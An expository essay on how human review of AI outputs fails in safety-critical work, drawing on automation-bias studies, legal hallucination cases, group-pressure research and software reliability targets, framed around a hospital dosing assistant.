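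Experience helps people catch errors somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
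|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups perform almost equally when the suggestions are correct, so a hospital that observed its staff only while the software was working well would not find out which of them could catch the software's errors.

The doctors in these studies were making diagnoses. Approving a finished draft may be harder to do carefully, since the doctor can send it without forming an opinion. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained significant errors. One draft attributed a child's diabetic emergency to a stomach bug, and another did not flag signs of a possible blood clot.

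PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty drafts, yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and that only one doctor corrected all four.

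Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of checking would count those doctors as having checked the draft. However, this was a small simulation, and doctors may read more carefully when replying to real patients.

### When people and AI do better together

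*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

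| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for overruling it.

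Most of these experiments predate today's language models, and about 85% of the results came from tasks that involved choosing among fixed options. Results were better on average for creative tasks, such as producing text or an image, but there were too few to be sure that a person and an AI together did better than the better of the two alone.

In some trials, people using language models did much better than people alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 students. Students who used a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't. They had a lot of room to improve because they were novices facing difficult diseases. In the test of 91 prescribing errors described earlier, pharmacists using a model also did better than the pharmacists or the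 model alone.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which specialists gained less. The 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and scans, either unaided or with advice from GPT-4. The group that gained most from the advice was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group. GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than every group of radiologists, so on these cases letting them overrule the model lowered overall accuracy.

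Such experiments don't show that a hospital should remove the pharmacist, because the person and the model in them usually see the same case. A pharmacist who can phone the ward or order a new blood test can get information that the assistant lacks, and can catch errors it made for want of that information.

People can also ignore good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. For half of them, GPT-4o read the notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

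An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The panel considered their decision unjustified in 72% of cases. Officers with the model wrote better notes and treatment plans than those without it, but treatment failed for about 2% of patients in both groups. Agweyu and colleagues could not rule out a modest benefit.

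### Citations that nobody looked up

A legal citation is much easier to check than a diagnosis. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute and needs no special judgment to see that it does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer who had used ChatGPT cited ten fabricated authorities. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects such decisions from courts around the world, including those in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material and a few in which AI use was only alleged.

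The database held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. Many involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to check a citation. But US decisions involving lawyers also rose, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October, according to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026).

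These lawyers had the knowledge, the authority and access to independent evidence, but they did not open the cases they cited. Penalties and training have not stopped the problem. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in the other side's fees. Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, notes that the filings continue despite court orders on AI use and courses on legal ethics. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one state has changed its court rules to require verification that the authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited".

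Fabricated citations sometimes get past several readers. Charlotin lists a Georgia case from May 2026 in which both a prosecutor and a judge relied on hallucinated material, and the state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

The database can't show how often lawyers' checks fail, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. Its growth could reflect wider use of AI, more suspicious judges or both. Courts also have a safeguard that hospitals lack when prescribing drugs, because the opposing lawyer has a strong motive to look up every citation.

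### Notes that leave nothing to check against

Doctors increasingly use AI to record consultations and draft the notes. In 2024, Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann of the Associated Press reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, sometimes inserted sentences that nobody had spoken. They also reported that Nabla's medical transcription product, which was built on Whisper, deleted the original recordings. A doctor who reads such a note a week later can compare it only with memory. If the note says that the patient takes a certain drug, careful reading cannot establish whether the patient said so.

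Checking notes soon after the consultation can work well. *For the record*, a review of research on these tools, cites a finding that human editing cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. In a survey of British family doctors, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the 141 who used such tools found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant, but the doctors may have missed serious ones.

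Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, collected 70 complete survey responses in late 2024 from people in medicine and research. The most common response to hallucinations was cross-checking with outside sources, which 51 people reported, while 12 reported consulting colleagues. But only 23 of the 75 participants were physicians, and most of the rest were researchers or data analysts. People also cannot report the errors they missed in a survey, and those who say they cross-check may not do it for every answer.

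The same paper gives better evidence of how hard the task is. Seven medical experts marked hallucinations in models' answers about 20 published cases, using any reference works they liked. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, their agreement was 0.27 on the type of error and 0.35 on how dangerous it was. One model's summary left out the patient's earlier gastric bypass, which was crucial to the diagnosis. One expert flagged the omission, while two others flagged only problems with the order of events.

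### What review costs

Suppose the hospital's assistant makes one error in every 200 outputs, a pharmacist catches 70% of the errors, and each review takes two minutes. Of the 50 errors in 10,000 outputs, the pharmacist catches 35 and misses 15. The reviews take about 333 hours, more than eight weeks of full-time work. On average, the pharmacist comes across one error every 6 hours and 40 minutes, far longer than the half hour for which people can keep watch.

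| Error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors missed per 10,000 outputs | Hours of review per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 70% | 15 | 9.5 |
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 33 | 20 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 70% | 1.5 | 95 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 33% | 3.3 | 200 |

The 33% is roughly the share of errors the doctors caught in the drafted messages, where more than one draft in five was wrong. They might well catch a smaller share if errors were rarer.

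A more accurate model is still worth having, even if it makes the pharmacist careless. An assistant that makes one error in 2,000 outputs makes 5 in 10,000, so fewer errors get through than the original 15 even if the pharmacist catches none. But the hospital would then be paying for 333 hours of review that adds no safety, and might wrongly count that review as a second safeguard.

Two minutes may also be too short. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, 10,000 outputs would take 750 hours. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than they would have spent writing them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a New York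 health system used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that received no response. A hospital under pressure to save time will be tempted to shorten the reviews, and its figures for time saved won't include the errors missed as a result.

### Changing how people check

One remedy is for the pharmacist to choose a dose before seeing the assistant's. If the pharmacist writes 250 mg and the assistant suggests 500 mg, the disagreement is hard to overlook. But people who have already made up their minds may ignore good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a view but did little for those who had. The Kenyan alerts also responded to what the clinical officers had already entered, which may be one reason the officers so often did not follow the alerts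 fully. The hospital could reduce this problem by holding every disputed order until someone has looked up the patient's kidney test.

Another is to show the model's reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues gave three groups of radiologists GPT-4's advice in different formats:

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working unaided | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
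| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors. The comparison with the list fits that conclusion, though the list may have made radiologists feel that it covered every possibility. The comparison with the bare diagnosis doesn't, because radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often in both groups. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases in which its advice was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that neither explanations nor confidence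 levels made a significant difference across the experiments they pooled.

Sources let readers check an answer against something outside the model, but only if they open them. Charlotin's database includes fabricated citations from lawyers whose listed tools were LexisNexis and CoCounsel, which are made for legal research. A link to the formulary would help the pharmacist more if the software also displayed the row for failing kidneys beside the dose, so that checking the dose took no extra step.

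Flagging doubtful answers has better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 72 doctors with AI training into two groups. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three models of different families.

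*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. If all three models made the same error, the traffic light could also do harm by showing the doctor a green light beside a wrong dose.

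Flags can also cut the workload if the pharmacist reviews only flagged outputs. The best confidence signal in Hu's tests could flag 90% of errors, along with about a third of correct answers. For the hospital's 10,000 outputs, that means about 3,300 reviews, which would take 111 hours instead of 333. The pharmacist would see about one error in every 74 outputs reviewed. If they still caught 70% of the errors they saw, 18 or 19 would get through in total, compared with 15 under full review. If the more frequent errors kept them alert enough to catch 78%, about 15 would get through, the same as under full review, in a third of the time.

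All these calculations depend on the share of errors that the pharmacist catches, which a hospital can't learn from the errors it knows about. It could measure that share by planting errors, as airport software does when it inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage. Reviewing 200 wrong doses hidden among the 10,000 real outputs would take under seven extra hours and let the hospital estimate the pharmacist's detection rate to within about six percentage points. The planted errors would also keep the pharmacist in practice, though whether that makes people better at catching a language model's real errors remains to be tested. The planted errors have to resemble the assistant's real mistakes, because a pharmacist who catches every planted dose of 50,000 mg may still pass 500 mg for a patient with failing kidneys. If the pharmacist approves a planted dose, the software must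 cancel it before it reaches a patient.

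## How do group pressures weaken the checking?

A pharmacist who spots a wrong dose still has to object to it, sometimes after a doctor and a nurse have accepted it. Adding reviewers should strengthen a check, because each may notice something the others missed, but reviewers also influence one another. Groupthink, conformity and the normalization of deviance are three different ways that influence can let an error through, and people often confuse them.

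### Groupthink

In 1961, President Kennedy and his advisers approved the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis asked how such able people could have agreed on such a bad plan. He concluded that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. He found the same pattern in the American failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor and in decisions about the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

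Janis thought that closeness was necessary for groupthink but not enough to cause it. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) lists the other conditions. The group is cut off from outsiders, its leader is not impartial, it has no methodical way of reaching decisions, and its members have similar backgrounds and views. They are also under stress, with little hope of finding anything better than the leader's plan.

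Janis describes eight symptoms of groupthink. The group feels invulnerable, explains away warnings, never questions its own morality and holds crude stereotypes of its opponents. Members put pressure on doubters, keep their own doubts to themselves and take silence for agreement. Some act as "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the adviser Arthur Schlesinger objected in a memorandum but kept quiet in meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took him aside at a party and told him not to press his objections further.

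The evidence for Janis's full model of groupthink is thin. Janis worked from case studies of decisions he already knew had failed, plus two successes for comparison, and symptoms are easy to find when the outcome is known. Aldag reports that few studies have tested the full model directly. In a 2000 experiment, Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions. Two were supported, and seven relationships were statistically significant in the opposite direction. Other researchers found that closer groups voiced more dissent, although Janis had made closeness the central condition for groupthink.

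Janis also insisted that nearly all the symptoms of groupthink had to be present, so a hospital team that merely agrees too quickly with an AI system does not meet his definition. The looser idea that groups sometimes value agreement over examining doubts is older than his theory and has better support.

### Conformity

Solomon Asch found that people can go along with a group's wrong answer even without any of Janis's conditions. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), he describes having groups of seven to nine students say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one student in each group were working for him, and these students gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. People judging alone make this mistake less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced a false majority went along with it 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

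Students erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Larger majorities, of up to 15, made little further difference.

These students were judging simple lines, with no crisis and no group plan to defend. Some decided they must be wrong, while others went along even though they suspected the majority was mistaken. In groupthink, by contrast, members come to believe in the group's plan and suppress their doubts without meaning to.

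The effect has lasted. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 students in Bern and got an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid a Swiss franc for each correct answer. They cite an average error rate of 25% across 44 earlier replications. They describe a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues in which a reward for accuracy reduced conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. A kidney dose is harder to judge than the length of a line, so high stakes might make a pharmacist rely more on colleagues.

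### Normalization of deviance

In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven crew members. Groupthink was the dominant explanation for a decade, according to Astronomy magazine, until the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered another.

The shuttle's boosters had rubber seals called O-rings, which engineers thought might fail in the cold. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. Vaughan found that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and had consistently followed it, though she had expected the records to show managers breaking rules.

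The O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights, and people at NASA knew. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. When damage became frequent, it began to look normal. Each decision to fly set a precedent for the next, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the decision had been right. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting that foam broke off the fuel tank during launch.

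Before Challenger, 24 shuttle launches had succeeded. That record was limited evidence of safety, because even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of losing the shuttle, 24 successes in a row would still happen 38% of the time (0.96²⁴).

Normalization of deviance can occur even in a group whose members speak freely and never give in to a majority. It needs only a known fault, a series of good outcomes and a reason to keep going.

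### How a wrong dose gets past a team

An AI assistant usually answers before anyone else has formed a view. Suppose a hospital team is discussing the kidney patient with the AI's recommendation of 500 mg on the screen. The doctor says it looks fine and the nurse agrees. The pharmacist is now in the position of Asch's student, and would have to contradict two colleagues and the AI's fluent explanation to object. Yet the colleagues' agreement may add no evidence, since both took the dose from the screen.

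Reviewers can also check less carefully because they assume that someone else has checked, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Suppose one pharmacist working alone catches 70% of wrong doses. Two who each caught 70% independently would together miss only 9%. But if each relied on the other and caught only 40%, together they would miss 36%, more than the 30% missed by the one pharmacist working alone.

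Careful reviewers can fail too if they all depend on the same information. NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four tiers, was adversarial by design and was open to all. Vaughan found that the upper tiers nevertheless relied on the project engineers' analysis of the O-rings, so they ratified it each time. If the assistant's summary wrongly gives a patient's kidney function as normal, a doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist who read only that summary will have no reason to question a 500 mg dose.

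Deadlines and adoption targets discourage people from objecting. NASA needed to keep to its launch schedule partly to secure its yearly funding from Congress. A hospital might similarly promise its board that staff will approve 90% of the assistant's doses within two minutes. A pharmacist who holds an order misses the target that day, while the harm from a wrong dose may appear days later on another ward.

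Standards can slip in this setting without anyone deciding to lower them. Suppose the hospital requires a kidney test no more than two days old. On a busy day, staff accept one that is three days old, and the patient is fine, as most such patients would be. Accepting three-day-old tests becomes usual, then week-old ones. The staff see a growing record of safe exceptions, and nobody compares the current practice with the original rule.

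### Experiments with agreeing AI advisers

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems exert group pressure too, mostly with everyday judgments. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 people in Asia through a crowdsourcing site. Participants read short profiles and predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered alone, saw advice from one, three or five AI models, and then answered again. Each model was right 70% of the time.

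Three advisers worked slightly better than one, raising accuracy on the income task from 70.6% to 73.7%, but five brought no clear further gain. With three, it mattered a great deal whether they all agreed:

| Task | Kept a correct answer when the wrong AI majority was unanimous | ... when it was split 2–1 | Switched to the correct answer when the right AI majority was unanimous | ... when it was split 2–1 |
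|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

People followed the panel more often when it was unanimous, whether it was right or wrong. On the income task, they gave up a correct answer about four times in five when all three models contradicted it. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group pressure, because the researchers did not control when the models agreed. The models may have been unanimously wrong mainly on misleading profiles, which would also have made people doubt their own answers.

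In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) controlled the agreement among the agents. Their 127 participants discussed matters of opinion and factual statements with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds. On the factual statements, participants' opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when one agent opposed them and two supported them. The second result is unsurprising, since most of the agents supported the participant, and it doesn't show that a dissenter protects people from a wrong majority.

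A third, more worrying condition started with one opponent and two supporters, but the supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds. By the end, participants' confidence had risen about 0.77 standard deviations more than it did with a single steady opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like mounting evidence even if the underlying information stays the same.

Other results are mixed. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) found that people felt more social pressure from three or five agents that disagreed with them than from one. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites two robot versions of Asch's experiment, only one of which found significant conformity. It also cites a finding that children conform to groups of robots while adults tend to resist.

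Teams with shared AI assistants can resist bad advice fairly well. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams, each with two AI teammates. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer before seeing the AIs' suggestions. They let a wrong suggestion replace a correct answer only 1.7% of the time. But when the team was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion from the other AI 64.5% of the time.

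Trivia is not safety-critical work, since a wrong answer only loses points, and the players have no patient's record to consult. Still, the tournament suggests a danger for hospitals. A doctor who has settled on 500 mg and had it confirmed by one assistant may give little attention to a second assistant's answer of 250 mg, even though that disagreement is the most useful information on the screen.

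### Corroboration that goes in a circle

A team unsure of the dose might search the web. In the Communications of the ACM column, Denning objects that models have already been trained on what is there, and warns that truth on the internet tends to be "whatever a group says it is".

Suppose a popular health page wrongly gives the dose for patients with failing kidneys as 500 mg, and other sites copy it. A model learns the dose from those pages and repeats it to users, some of whom post it online. A pharmacist who searches for confirmation then finds a dozen pages that agree with the model, but some are the pages it learned from and others repeat its answer.

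Such agreement is weak evidence, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a page is four times as likely to give 500 mg if that dose is right as if it is wrong, and the pharmacist starts at even odds. One page raises the odds that the dose is right to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Three pages that reached the figure independently raise the odds to 4³ = 64 to 1, or about 98%. Copies of one page leave the probability at 80%, however many there are.

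Lee and Lee warn of "trust laundering", in which several AI agents repeat one doubtful source until users believe it because so many agents agree. They propose that software show whether agents rely on the same source, but they did not test this.

Science also settles questions partly by agreement. Denning draws on the philosopher Bruno Latour, who argued that a claim becomes a fact as it gains allies. But scientists are supposed to support a claim only after experiments have tested it and doubters have challenged it.

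A source in the training data can still correct a model, so Denning's argument goes too far if it implies otherwise. The official label for the antibiotic may well have been in that data, but reading it would still expose a wrong dose. A source's independence depends on where it got its figure. A trial in patients with failing kidneys is independent of the copied web pages, even if its results were also in the training data.

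### Independent answers and dissent

The hospital could have each reviewer write down a dose before seeing anyone else's. This removes the pressure while they are deciding, but it does not stop them from giving in later. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, all the participants recorded their own answers first, and many still abandoned correct ones. The written answers are useful mainly as a record. If the pharmacist wrote 250 mg before joining the others at 500 mg, the software can mark the order as disputed.

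Janis recommended that at least one member of a group play devil's advocate. The best evidence that dissent works comes from Asch's line-matching experiments, in which students' errors fell to a quarter of their usual level when a single partner gave the correct answer. Even a partner who disagreed with the majority by choosing a worse line reduced the error rate to 9%. But if the partner later joined the majority, students conformed about as often as if they had never had support.

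Asch's dissenters were often following instructions, but the students didn't know that. His results therefore show the effect of dissent that seems sincere, which may be stronger than the effect of a colleague objecting because it is their turn. Janis describes how a group can neutralize a regular critic, as when President Johnson greeted one doubter about Vietnam with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing."

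An AI system could also act as the critic. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, so the group had to pool its information. In some groups, a language model summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement seemed to come too soon. The model was not told which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of the groups without the model.

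The design can't separate the effect of the devil's advocate from the effects of the summaries and prompts. Groups with the model were also much more likely to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose. Because success required a unanimous vote, some of the gain may reflect easier agreement instead of better judgment. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 281 groups, in which a language model acting as facilitator led people to share more information. Neither the model nor a human facilitator significantly affected the final decision. Neither experiment compared an assigned critic with a sincere one, so a hospital has better grounds for protecting a pharmacist who really disagrees than for appointing someone to argue the other side.

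### Safety staff and the power to stop

NASA's history shows how hard it is to protect people who disagree. After Challenger, a presidential commission called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each space center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director. Vaughan writes that these organizations still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. After the second shuttle accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had stayed silent and so could not provide "checks and balances".

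Separate funding would not have been enough. NASA also had an independent outside safety panel, but it inspected only occasionally and rarely heard of a problem unless NASA's engineers had already called it serious. The two accidents show what independence requires, though they cannot prove that a truly independent office would have prevented the second. In a hospital, the people who check the assistant should not report to the manager responsible for its adoption, and they should be able to run their own tests on real cases.

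Checkers also need the power to stop an order when they are unsure. NASA halted flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but kept flying with ambiguous ones. On the eve of the Challenger launch, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade managers that it was unsafe. A hospital can reverse that burden of proof by letting a pharmacist hold any disputed dose until someone produces a current kidney test. Delay is also risky for a patient with a serious infection, so the hospital has to decide in advance who may release a held order, and should exclude anyone who has an adoption target to meet.

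## How reliable must a safety-critical system be, and can testing show it?

A hospital whose assistant has harmed nobody in a year is in much the same position as NASA after 24 safe shuttle launches. To judge whether that record is good enough, the hospital needs to set a maximum acceptable failure rate and know which failure rates a clean record can rule out.

### What the targets count

The best-known target, from civil aviation, is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, manufacturers calculate an average rate by dividing the number of times they expect a failure over the working life of every airplane of a type by the total hours those airplanes will fly.

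Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would have about a one in ten chance of experiencing the failure at least once in 30 years. They don't consider the target unreasonable, because an aircraft has many systems that could bring it down.

In addition to numerical targets, the FAA requires manufacturers to assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely that is, and to design the airplane so that the failure is not catastrophic. Littlewood and Strigini note that the 10⁻⁹ figure excludes software faults, which manufacturers have to control through how they develop the software.

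Many other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with different units for systems that rarely have to act and systems in frequent use:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, for a system needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for a system needed more often |
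|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

An overview from the IEC (2022), which publishes the standard, gives the example of a machine that, without protection, would kill someone about once in 10 years. A safety system that cuts this risk by a factor of 80, which is within SIL 1, would reduce the rate to about once in 800 years.

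Whether once in 800 years is rare enough is partly a political question. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, a level of risk that people routinely accept in daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West think democratic institutions should set such thresholds, and they object that AI companies are now setting them for their own products.

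### Why 99% accuracy is not a failure rate

An assistant with 99% accuracy on a benchmark is wrong once in 100 questions, which looks like the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. But the levels count only dangerous failures, and an assistant in constant use belongs in the column for failures per hour. Converting accuracy into that unit takes three more numbers:

harmful errors per hour = uses per hour × error rate × share of errors that could do serious harm × share of those that the checks miss.

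Suppose a hospital asks its assistant for 100 doses an hour and 1% are wrong. One wrong dose in 50 could do serious harm, and the hospital's checks miss one in ten of those. That gives 100 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 harmful errors per hour, or about one every three weeks, which is 200 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. If a small clinic uses the same assistant once a day, with the same checks, the rate falls to about one in 137 years, which would be within the SIL 2 band even though the model is no more accurate.

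A flight-control computer takes in new readings about ten times a second, according to *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli. At 99% accuracy, it would make an error about every ten seconds. To keep the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight below one in a billion, it can make no more than about three errors in every million billion readings.

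### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance that n uses in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n clean trials can ask how large p could be before such a record became very unlikely, say less than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

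p ≈ 3/n.

If a system goes through n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such test series would have no failures. NASA's 24 launches without a failure could rule out only failure rates above about 12%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 uses | 300 uses |
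| 1 in 10,000 uses | 30,000 uses |
| 1 in 1,000,000 uses (10⁻⁶) | 3 million uses |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

If one failure occurred during the test, the hospital would need about 4.7 million uses instead of 3 million to support the same claim of one failure in a million uses.

Butler and Finelli drew the same conclusion for aircraft software. They calculated that a system meeting a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights would run for more than a million years, on average, before it first failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

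Littlewood and Strigini argued that someone who starts with no opinion about a system, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure, should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. To give it the same chance of lasting a billion more hours, that person would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failure.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Computers can simulate far more testing than they could in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), where they accepted that this had moved the limits on what testing can show and stressed that they had never set a fixed number beyond which no claim was possible. But as tests become easier to run, more of the doubt is about the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each answer is right.

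The oracle is a serious obstacle to testing a language model. A hospital can quickly generate 3 million doses with the model, but someone has to know the right dose in every case. At two minutes per dose, pharmacists would need 100,000 hours to check them, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. If they noticed only 70% of wrong doses, the hospital would need 4.3 million cases with no reported error to support the same claim. Using a second language model as the oracle would be quicker, but the two models may share errors, which would not appear in the results.

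Fixing each bug as it turns up does not avoid the need for long testing either. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough for flight control, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Each repair can also introduce a new bug, so failure-free running before the repair is weaker evidence that the repaired program is reliable.

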